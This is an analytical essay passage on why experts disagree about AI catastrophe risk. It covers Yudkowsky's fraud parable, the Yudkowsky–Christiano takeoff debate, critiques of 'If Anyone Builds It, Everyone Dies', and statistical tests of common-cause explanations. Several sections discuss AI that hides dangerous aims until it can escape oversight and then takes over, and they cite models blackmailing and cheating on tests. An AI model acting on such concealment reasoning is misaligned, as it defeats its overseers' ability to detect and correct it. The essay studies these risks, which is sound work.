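Two people on the Effective Altruism Forum had a dispute of this sort. One gave a probability below 0.001% that any single being will have more power than everyone else combined within ten years, and pointed out that Elon Musk's fortune equals only about 0.5% of the value of the world's listed companies. The other replied that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* suddenly did. Both appealed to the past, but they disagreed about whether a superintelligent AI would be more like a very rich man or a new species, and counting past cases can't settle that question.

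### Yudkowsky's parable of the fraudulent fund

Yudkowsky made the general point in a 2024 parable. A spokesperson for "Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated" announces that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years, a return of 20% a year. The spokesperson says that only someone who believes elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives would expect a different result for the next investors. Another character, the Epistemologist, answers that predicting future payments from past ones also relies on something nobody has observed. Both an honest investor and a fraudster paying early investors with later investors' money would have made the past payments.

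Suppose a fraud like this has a one in five chance of collapsing each year, while an honest fund never fails. An honest fund is then only about three times as likely as a fraud to have five perfect years (1/0.8⁵ ≈ 3.1). Someone who initially thought fraud a hundred times as likely as honesty should still think fraud about 33 times as likely after seeing those five years.

Another character, the Scientist, suggests that simply extending the past is at least more empirical. The Epistemologist partly agrees. If every measurement of an electron's mass has given the same answer, and you know nothing else relevant, you should expect the same answer next time. But we know a lot about money and fraud besides this fund's record. The Scientist doesn't expect Bankman to keep paying after a nuclear war, so he uses such knowledge too.

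The spokesperson also boasts that the prediction of 144% is falsifiable, whereas the Epistemologist can't say when the fund will collapse. The Epistemologist replies that it is easier to refute the claim that a coin always lands heads than the claim that it is fair, but this is no reason to believe that a coin found in the street always lands heads.

Yudkowsky then applies this to AI, arguing that a system clever enough to know what its developers want to see could behave well whether or not it shared their aims. Companies also train models not to say alarming things, so the models behave well partly because they were selected to.

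Several readers thought the parable was unfair to empiricists. They said a real empiricist would look beyond Bankman's payments to the usual returns on investments and the long history of fraud. People who offer deals this good have usually turned out to be cheats, so an empiricist could conclude without any deep theory that the fund is probably a fraud. Another reader answered that deciding to compare Bankman with everyone who has offered such deals, instead of with his own past, requires theory. That is true, but the choice is easy in this case because the world has seen many investment frauds, whereas it has seen no superintelligent AI.

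This difference weakens the analogy in another way. Investors have good evidence that steady returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to earn honestly. One critic pointed out that nothing comparable is known about advanced AI, which might pursue its goals as mildly as current systems do. Others complained that Yudkowsky had chosen a very weak opponent. One of them looked for people who make the crude argument that AI is safe just because it hasn't destroyed the world yet, and found none.

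A further objection is that simple rules of induction work in limited domains. You can predict how a pendulum will swing without starting from fundamental physics. Laplace's rule works well when the cases are random draws from one population, and machine learning often succeeds by assuming that new data will resemble the training data. Under another simple rule, a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, if we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its life. If the task-length trend began in 2019, the rule gives it an even chance of lasting until about 2034. If the faster growth since 2024 is a separate trend, the date is about 2029. These rules are useful when there is no better information, but someone still has to decide when the trend began and whether the rule's conditions hold.

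### Steinhardt on changes in kind

Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. In an essay in his 2022 series, he used four main examples to argue that increases in quantity have repeatedly produced changes in kind, a pattern he called emergence.

Cheap storage made it practical to learn from data. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. A researcher had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first such model until 1988. Faster computers then allowed deep neural networks to overtake simpler methods that had worked better on a small scale. Later, large language models could do a new task after seeing a few examples in a prompt, though nobody had trained them specifically for this.

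The last example, grokking, occurs within a single model. A network trained on certain artificial mathematics problems answered every training question correctly after 1,000 steps but got almost every new question wrong. After about 100,000 steps its score on new questions began to rise sharply, and by a million steps it was almost perfect. Someone extrapolating from the first 50,000 steps would have expected it to keep failing on new questions.

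Steinhardt dated these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that pure trend extrapolation undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends break increasingly often. He acknowledged that his list probably favoured recent and striking cases. Four hand-picked events can't establish how often trends break, but they show that a trend that has been smooth so far can still break.

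A reader objected that all of this evidence came from the Engineering side, and asked whether the Philosophy side had ever made better predictions. Steinhardt replied that he hadn't claimed the Philosophy side was superior. He thought the usual mixture in machine learning was about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy. He recommended a mixture closer to half and half, though he put himself at 70% empiricism.

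In another essay in the series, "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far", Steinhardt argued that findings about current systems often remain true even after such changes in kind. He cited adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate alterations that cause a model to make mistakes. Researchers described them in image classifiers in 2013, and much larger and more capable models were still vulnerable to them years later. The two essays are compatible, because a trend can change while a fact about how neural networks learn stays true. Steinhardt thought that one has to reason about which findings will last and what might stop them.

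### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil made the opposite complaint, that theorists neglect evidence, in their November 2025 essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work. Their essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will acquire alien preferences and kill everyone while pursuing them.

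Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil found almost no research on real models in the chapter that makes this central argument. The chapter relies instead on a dialogue between two aliens and stories about an invented AI company. The book's online appendix does list real cases, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and his colleagues reply that these are human vices, so the cases fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives.

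The essay calls for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. It also criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for discounting models' friendly behaviour on the grounds that developers trained them to be friendly. One could explain away anyone's behaviour like this. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

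The cookie example works because people have known many coworkers and heard of very few poisoners, but they have no such experience with superintelligent AI. Readers who defended the book's conclusion added that current models may be too weak to deceive their developers successfully, in which case both sides would expect them to behave well and their good behaviour should change few minds. This is a good reply, but if Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating in today's models as evidence for their theory, then by the rules of probability the absence of such behaviour would have been at least some evidence against it.

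The essay also makes a theoretical argument. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children yet produced people who use contraception. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will very likely think so too.

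One reader replied that training affects all those parameters only through a simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating them, and that the genome likewise sets the rules by which a brain learns. Developers can change every parameter, but they don't know what most of them do. The essay is right that evolution and training differ, but that doesn't mean developers can reliably choose a model's motives. Another reader said that AI wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness might be bad enough. That may be true, but it is a different argument from the book's.

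The deepest disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will have to get alignment right on the first try, because all their tests will be on systems too weak to kill everyone. The essay answers that people made cars, aeroplanes and electricity safe through successive versions, and that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. It expects many intermediate stages in which AI, like Microsoft today, is powerful but not all-powerful, so that developers can find and fix faults.

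Learning from intermediate systems works only if they reveal their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which might grow up slowly and still wait until they were fully grown to attack. Ordinary technology provides little evidence about this, because most machines can't conceal a defect. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial exception. Their software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Although people had designed this deception, it still took about six years to come to light.

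## How a preference for one method could settle many disputed questions at once

A person has to decide how closely present AI systems resemble those that could cause a catastrophe before answering most of the six cruxes. They can rely on measurements of present systems if they think the resemblance is close, but have to reason from general principles if they think it is slight. If people make that decision once and apply it to each of these cruxes, a single preference could determine their positions on all of them.

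### What each method implies for the six cruxes

Theoretical arguments about agents don't help much in predicting when superhuman AI will arrive. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain shows that machines can eventually have general intelligence, but he doesn't think it shows when they will. Extrapolating the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete suggests an early date. Base rates suggest a later one, since past technologies took decades to change the economy. So people who follow trends, rather than theorists, have the most reason to expect superhuman AI soon.

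A theorist might expect AI progress to be sudden because AI can work on improving AI. Each improvement could speed up the next, so progress might accelerate sharply once AI does most of the research. Someone who extends a trend expects next year's models to beat this year's by about the usual margin, but that margin may be large. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold a year, AI goes from half a day's work to a week's work in one year. Office workers may find that change abrupt even though it follows a smooth trend.

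The next disputed question is whether such systems will pursue goals of their own. A theorist expects any system that can finish long, difficult projects to keep working towards a distant result and find ways round obstacles, which is most of what it means to have a goal. Someone who extrapolates from current models observes that they usually do the task and stop, but must also take into account the break-ins of July 2026.

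A theorist worries about good behaviour in training because different goals can produce it. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants high ratings will act alike as long as helping earns high ratings. An extrapolator is more likely to share Amodei's optimism, though Irving was also extrapolating when he took Sparrow's racist poems as a warning.

The two methods conflict most directly over whether people would notice the danger in time. A theorist may expect AI to hide a dangerous aim until it can succeed, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy of captive dragons, while an extrapolator expects weak systems to fail visibly first, as early cars and aeroplanes did.

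The theory of idealized agents doesn't cover governments, so both camps argue from history about how society will respond to AI risk. In 2021 Ngo thought it likely that governments and wider society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID-19. Yudkowsky, the best-known theorist, took the same pandemic as a reason for pessimism and distrusted any forecast that needed politics to go better than it ever had. He also thought a ban on advanced AI would be much harder to achieve than the ban on chemical weapons, because few people had wanted those weapons and many people profit from AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, agreed and added that the Soviet Union had agreed to ban biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

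| Crux | Theoretical argument about agents | Trends and current behaviour | Base rates of past technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will superhuman AI arrive? | Gives no date | Soon | Over decades |
| How suddenly? | Suddenly, once AI improves AI | Steadily, but perhaps very fast | Gradually |
| Will it have goals of its own? | Yes | Mostly not so far | No, if AI is like other machines |
| Will good behaviour carry over? | Not reliably | Mostly, with gaps | Leaves it open |
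| Will danger show itself in time? | Perhaps not | Yes, in small failures | Yes, in accidents |
| Will society respond well? | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Mixed record |

Theoretical argument supports the dangerous answer to the four cruxes in the middle and gives no clear answer to the other two. Even on those four, a moderate difference in trust can produce a large difference in overall credence. Suppose theory supports a 90% credence in the dangerous answer to each, and extrapolation supports 20%. Someone who gives theory 80% of the weight will have a credence of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% on each crux, and someone who gives it 20% will have a credence of 34%. If a catastrophe requires the dangerous answer to be true on all four, and both people multiply their four credences, the first arrives at 33% and the second at about 1.3%.

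Multiplying is a mistake if their uncertainty is about which method to trust, because a method that fails on one of these cruxes will probably fail on the others. They should instead calculate the overall risk under each method and average the two results. That gives 53% and 13%, a fourfold gap instead of a 25-fold one. The numbers are invented, but they show that people can disagree more than their difference in method justifies.

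### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the speed of takeoff

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a long written debate with Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback. They argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Christiano had predicted a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy was growing at 3% or 4%, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than people are used to. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

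Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already be so valuable that companies would sell it and transform the economy with it. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. His analogy was a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. A small change to the design that raises the average to 1.001 would make them grow to about 22 billion instead.

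He thought an AI's conduct could change just as abruptly. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it does has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason. A small, smooth gain in ability would then be enough to turn a well-behaved system into a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also both argued from history, often from the same cases. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees' brains have nearly the same design as ours, but that chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He inferred that small changes to a mind can greatly change what it can do. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. He expected AI's usefulness to rise steadily because companies will work on it from the start. Yudkowsky called this an argument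 from ignorance, since a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that engineering will go smoothly. His objection was correct, but the difference does make chimpanzees weaker evidence about AI.

They also disagreed about the board game Go, at which DeepMind's programs overtook the best human players in the 2010s. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had made 16 years of normal progress in about five. Allowing for extra hardware and for flaws in the ratings, Christiano put it about ten years ahead of schedule. He still didn't think this counted against his view, because few people had worked seriously on Go before and a large laboratory could make easy gains. He expected such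 jumps to become rarer as more money and people entered a field.

Yudkowsky saw the jump as a sample of how technology usually advances. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear pile were odd prototypes that started outside the main centres of investment, and he thought the first truly dangerous AI might be one too. Christiano answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered to transport, and that aviation became an ordinary industry along the way. He considered the atomic bomb close to the most sudden technological advance in history, but noted that even it took years and tens of billions of dollars.

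Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpreted new evidence differently. That November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, an algorithm that learned to play Atari video games from little data. By one estimate, a version of DeepMind's earlier MuZero would have needed about four times as much data to play as well. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if real, flatly contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that MuZero had not been the best earlier method for this task. He also guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain in a little-studied area did not greatly surprise him.

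Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the path to superhuman AI would be crowded. Christiano was sure that it would be, because so much money would be at stake. A reader objected that this depends on how a field is defined, since a small company can beat giants in a crowded industry if nobody else was trying its particular idea. Christiano's prediction of smooth curves thus relies on theory too, in this case a theory about how investors and researchers behave.

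Yudkowsky was not a pure theorist either. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, but the two struggled to find bets, partly because, as Yudkowsky observed, both would predict the next few years by extending straight lines. They could still say what would surprise them. Christiano would not expect a cheap new idea to help more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky said a training run costing $10 trillion would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. Their methods differed mainly over the last stage, when AI might begin to improve itself.

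### People who follow trends and reach alarm

Christiano favors extrapolation but is still worried, so the disagreement is not simply between worried theorists and calm extrapolators. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described as a three-year alarm bell. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

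In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10% and, if developers don't slow down, the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, but told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen.

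His alarm is compatible with his belief in smooth progress, because progress without jumps can still leave people very little time. In 2021 he described a future in which AI ability doubles about once a year until AI takes over the research, after which the doublings take six months, then three, and so on. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, they take at most 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months in total, however many there are. Physical limits would stop this at some point.

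He also said in 2021 that the danger from misaligned AI had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. Anyone who creates powerful competitors with different goals, whether slowly or quickly, can lose control of the future. Cotra noted during the debate that Shulman, who shared Christiano's expectation of smooth progress, put the chance of disaster higher than Christiano did.

In his long 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based his alarm about AI on trends. He added up the growth in computing power and the gains from better algorithms, each of which he put at roughly a factor of three a year, along with improvements that let models use their abilities more fully. Extending these trends, he thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he said this required only a belief in straight lines on a graph. He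 then went beyond extrapolation, arguing that vast numbers of automated researchers might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He considered alignment solvable but feared that it could easily go wrong at that pace.

The AI 2027 scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, also bases its dates on a trend and most of the danger on theory. Its forecast relied partly on METR's time horizons and assumed that the doublings would get faster. In one ending, AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone. The time horizon data can't show that AI will have such goals, so the scenario supports that claim with an argument about what training rewards.

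### People who use theory and reach calm

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued mainly on theoretical grounds against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He holds that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, research as a whole would go only ten times as fast.

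Thorstad and Christiano could use the same simple model and disagree about one number in it, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and the ratio is 0.5, growth explodes within a year. If the ratio is 0.9, it takes five years. At 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 each doubling takes longer than the last. A preference for theory doesn't determine the ratio. Measuring how much extra research each improvement takes would help, though the measurements might not hold once AI was doing the research.

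The economist Robin Hanson opposed Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to arrive like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries. He combined this precedent with economic theory, arguing that innovation mostly consists of small improvements that spread between firms, so no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

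Hanson was calm about one AI taking over, but he did not think that growth would always be slow. In other work he estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and suggested that another change of that size could cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mixed theory with history in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted. Progress in the laboratory can be fast while adoption is slow, because organisations have to change how they work and people have to learn what they can safely trust. They based this part of their case on past technologies such as electricity. They also made a conceptual argument that intelligence is not the same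 as power. They said that an AI becomes dangerous through what people allow it to control, so society can limit the danger without first making sure that the AI has good goals.

### Whether one scale is enough

A single scale from theory to extrapolation works best on the four cruxes in the middle of the table, and for people who judge future AI mainly by how current models behave. It works badly on timing because it would place Christiano and Aschenbrenner near Narayanan and Kapoor at the extrapolating end, although the first two think superhuman AI could be very close and the other two expect AI to transform the world over decades. The two pairs differ in whether they trust recent AI trends or the longer record of other technologies, so trust in trends and trust in base rates need separate scales.

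Separate scales still wouldn't explain why Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree, since both rely heavily on theory. Hanson reasons about markets in which many competitors copy one another, while Yudkowsky reasons about a single mind that becomes very good at getting what it wants. These theories tend to lead to different conclusions about whether one system could overpower everyone else. So to predict someone's position, it helps to know which theory they trust as well as how much they trust theory in general.

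Every such addition makes the explanation more accurate but also easier to fit to anyone after the fact. Three scales and a free choice of theory could explain almost any combination of answers to six questions. The simple division at least predicts that the people who expect a sudden takeoff will be the same people who fear losing control, which could turn out to be false. Christiano and Shulman are exceptions, because they expected smooth progress and still feared a takeover.

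## Common cause or other explanation: what would tell them apart

Suppose a survey confirmed that people who expect a sudden takeoff usually fear losing control of AI too, and that both views are more common among people who trust theory. This would fit the common-cause hypothesis, but also several other explanations. Telling them apart requires stating exactly what a common cause does to the correlation between its effects.

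### What a common cause does to a correlation

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave such an account in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. He held that if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), a common cause C of events A and B must do two things.

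- It raises the probability of each: A is more likely with C than without it, and so is B.
- It screens A off from B: P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and the same equation holds when C is absent. Once you know whether C happened, learning about A tells you nothing more about B.

Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% on those nights and 10% on others. Each is then ill 17% of the time. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. Among bad-food nights, both are ill 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so their illnesses are no longer correlated.

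In the dispute about AI, the proposed common cause is temperament. In a hypothetical group, half the people favour theory and half favour extrapolation. They answer five questions, each a crux. The theorists give the alarming answer to each question with probability 0.8, and the extrapolators with probability 0.2.

Across the whole group, half the answers to any crux are alarming. The probability that someone gives the alarming answer to two particular cruxes is ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34, compared with 0.25 if the answers were independent. The difference of 0.09, divided by the variance of a single answer (0.25), gives a correlation of 0.36. The chance that someone gives the same answer to all five is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%, compared with 6% for independent answers. Among the theorists alone, the probability of two alarming answers is 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8, so their answers are uncorrelated.

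The 33% alone is not evidence of a common cause. If everyone independently had an 80% chance of giving the alarming answer to each crux, 33% would still answer all five alike, though nearly all of these people would be alarmed. Hedden makes a related point about politics in *The Rational Partisan*. If people think independently and are each a little more likely to be right than wrong on each question, the fully correct set of answers will be more common than any other set. So a cluster of people who agree on everything may have formed because each of them tended to answer correctly.

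Screening off is also hard to observe. Suppose a questionnaire puts only 80% of people into the correct half of the group. Among the people it labels theorists, the correlation between two cruxes falls from 0.36 to only 0.26, even though temperament explains all of the original correlation. Some correlation will also remain if there is another common cause, such as a general tendency to worry. A remaining correlation is therefore compatible with both the hypothesis and rival explanations.

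Finally, the answers must be about distinct things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed experts on whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and on whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs. Anyone who understands both statements will tend to reject one if they accept the other. The resulting correlation needs no psychological explanation.

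### How small differences become a large gap

A common cause could also help explain the size of the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group's median credence in an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. This 167-fold gap may look too large to result from a difference in reasoning style alone.

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and the overall risk is the product of the probability of each step given the ones before. Someone who gives each step 72.5% arrives at an overall risk of 20%, and someone who gives each step 26% arrives at 0.12%. A difference of only about 2.8 times at each step thus produces a difference of about 167 times in the overall risk.

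Differences of this size add up to a large gap only if they point the same way. If the skeptic were 2.8 times less alarmed on three steps and 2.8 times more alarmed on the other two, the final gap would be only 2.8-fold. A shared temperament is one possible explanation for why the differences would line up. But the two groups could instead agree on four steps and differ 167-fold on the fifth, leaving no pattern across the steps to explain. We can't tell which is true from the final credences alone.

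### Rival explanations

**The answer to one crux can depend on the answer to another.** Someone who changes their mind about how suddenly superintelligence will arrive should also reconsider whether its dangers would become apparent in time. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, compares this to an engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and so gets every calculation about a landing wrong. One core error can explain many related mistakes, but not mistakes on unrelated subjects.

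Joshi is mainly interested in American politics, where people's views are correlated even on issues that seem unrelated. In a survey of 406 people about nine issues, support for a higher minimum wage had a correlation of 0.44 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans. A single underlying dimension accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers, about as much as it would if every pair of issues had a correlation of 0.37. That is close to the 0.36 in the example above. But the cruxes of AI risk are much more closely related than wages and policing, so the same correlation among them would be less surprising.

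If logical links explain the correlations, they should be strongest between cruxes that bear on each other, and should persist among people who reason in the same way. How well people expect society to respond would be an especially informative test, because neither theory nor extrapolation gives a clear answer to that question, and it has little to do with whether AI will have goals of its own. If people's answers about society's response and AI's goals were strongly correlated, general pessimism might explain it, but neither logic nor a preference for theory would explain it well.

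**The position may come first.** A person might become worried about AI for some other reason and then adopt whichever method supports the worry. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested an innocent version of this. Nobody has ever built an AI more capable than people in every way, no technology has killed everyone, and no supply chain has been able to run without human workers. Skeptics only need to point to this record, while concerned people have to explain, in several steps, why the future will be different. On this view, concerned people make long arguments because they are arguing against precedent, so the length doesn't show that they favor such arguments in general.

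A less innocent version is motivated reasoning. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes how people feel discomfort at evidence that threatens a belief they value, and turn away before properly considering it. People who pride themselves on seeking the truth are somewhat resistant to this, but not immune.

If either version is right, we should see people change methods when precedent favours their side. There are hints of this on both sides. Yudkowsky appealed to the record of past politics when he predicted that governments would handle AI badly, and Thorstad used theory to argue that rapid progress would not continue. Another reader of the institute's summary said that trusting long arguments counts as a difference in worldview only if concerned people also trust such arguments on most other questions. If they trust them only about AI, it may be special pleading.

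Screening off can't show whether the method or the position came first. If a belief about one crux leads someone to trust theory, and trusting theory then shapes their view of another crux, the two views will be uncorrelated among people with the same method, just as they would be if the method had caused both. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether the belief or the method came first, or changing one of them experimentally.

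**Training or profession shapes both method and views on AI.** Philosophers and engineers learn different habits of argument, read different things about AI, and work with different colleagues. Their profession could affect their views on AI directly, and their method could be only a by-product of their training. If so, method would not predict those views among people in the same profession. But if training changes how people reason, and this changes their views, then temperament is still the common cause and training explains where it came from.

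The direction of such effects isn't obvious. One commenter on the institute's summary suspected that academic philosophy makes people trust long arguments less, because they see so many that convince their authors but no one else.

**Recruitment creates the correlation.** Suppose people's answers to five cruxes are independent and each is equally likely to be alarming or not, but a study accepts only people who give at least four alarming answers or at most one. Of the 32 possible combinations, 12 qualify, and four of those 12 include alarming answers to both cruxes in any given pair. The probability of two alarming answers is then 1/3 instead of 1/4, which makes the correlation 0.33. This is nearly as high as in the example with two temperaments, even though only the recruitment rule connects the answers.

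The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly about the overall risk, so any correlations among its participants' answers could partly be of this kind. Surveys that rely on volunteers can have a milder form of the same problem if people with strong views are more likely to reply.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) offer an explanation other than trust in theory or extrapolation. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, they argue that researchers disagree about AI because they disagree about what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that systems have more or less of. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to particular circumstances, with no common scale. When larger models improve steadily on many tests, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence,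 while a pluralist sees models getting better at those tests. Realists therefore worry more about superintelligence, and pluralists worry more about separate harms in areas such as employment and criminal justice.

This account could explain why Aschenbrenner, who relies on trends, and Yudkowsky, who relies on theory, are both alarmed, since they expect AI to become far more intelligent than people across the board. If it is right, people with the same idea of intelligence should have similar views on AI risk, whichever method they prefer. But Oldenburg and colleagues support the account with examples from published research and did not measure anyone's beliefs. They also allow for mixed positions, such as believing in one universal kind of intelligence while testing each ability separately.

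**Beliefs support one another without a common cause.** Someone who comes to expect sudden progress may find it easier to believe that safety tests will fail, and then that governments will be too slow. Each belief makes the others a little easier to accept, even where the logical link is weak.

Something similar can happen between people. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated agents who tried to answer two unrelated questions by running trials and sharing the results. The agents gave less weight to results from anyone whose beliefs differed from their own on either question. They often split into factions whose members agreed on both questions, even though the simulation included no ideology or personality differences. Weatherall and O'Connor say this shows only how factions could form, and they don't deny that some real factions have a common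 cause.

Chance partly determines which beliefs end up together in such a simulation. So if factions explain the AI dispute, communities that have little contact with each other should develop different combinations of views, whereas if temperament explains it, the same combinations should appear everywhere.

| Explanation | Does trust in theory on other topics predict views on AI? | What else should happen? |
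|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Yes | Cruxes are uncorrelated among people with the same temperament |
| One crux supports another | No | Persuading someone on one crux moves only the related ones |
| The position comes first | No | People switch methods when precedent favours them |
| Training or profession | Yes, but not within one profession | People in the same profession agree despite different methods |
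| Recruitment | Not in a random sample | Correlations shrink when a study recruits at random |
| Ideas about intelligence | Not among people who share the same idea | People who share the idea agree despite different methods |
| Mutual support | No | Persuading someone on one crux moves many others |
| Factions | No | Separate communities form different combinations |

### The one-factor test and its limits

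In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman faced a similar problem. He noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. Nobody could observe it directly, but his idea had a consequence he could check.

*Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (Wermuth and Marchetti, 2013) explains that if one hidden factor is the only thing connecting several answers, the correlation between any two answers equals the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. In the example with two temperaments, each crux has a loading of 0.6, so the correlation between any two cruxes is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

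Suppose four cruxes have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. They can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same result each time.

| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.72 and 0.30 | 0.216 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.54 and 0.40 | 0.216 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.45 and 0.48 | 0.216 |

The products match because each contains all four loadings exactly once. If cruxes 1 and 2 were also logically linked, their correlation might be 0.80 instead of 0.72. The top product would then be 0.24, and the mismatch would show that one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations. Wermuth and Marchetti show that the test also works for yes-or-no answers.

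Another check is to measure the correlation between two answers while holding all the other answers fixed. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2016) proves that under a single factor, this correlation must be weaker than the original one but can't reach zero. In the example with five cruxes, it would fall from 0.36 to 0.17.

The one-factor test can fail even when there is a single common cause. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when the hidden factor's effect on the answers isn't linear. For instance, moderate trust in theory might make no difference to someone's view of takeoff speed, while strong trust makes a large difference. Ying and colleagues devised a version that allows for such effects and applied it to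 survey data on attitudes to four kinds of dishonest behaviour. The results supported a single factor, which they interpreted as honesty.

A theory of temperament can also fit any survey result if it includes enough types of person. Five yes-or-no cruxes allow 32 combinations of answers, so 32 types, one for each combination, would cover them all. The hypothesis can be tested only if it limits the number of temperaments in advance.

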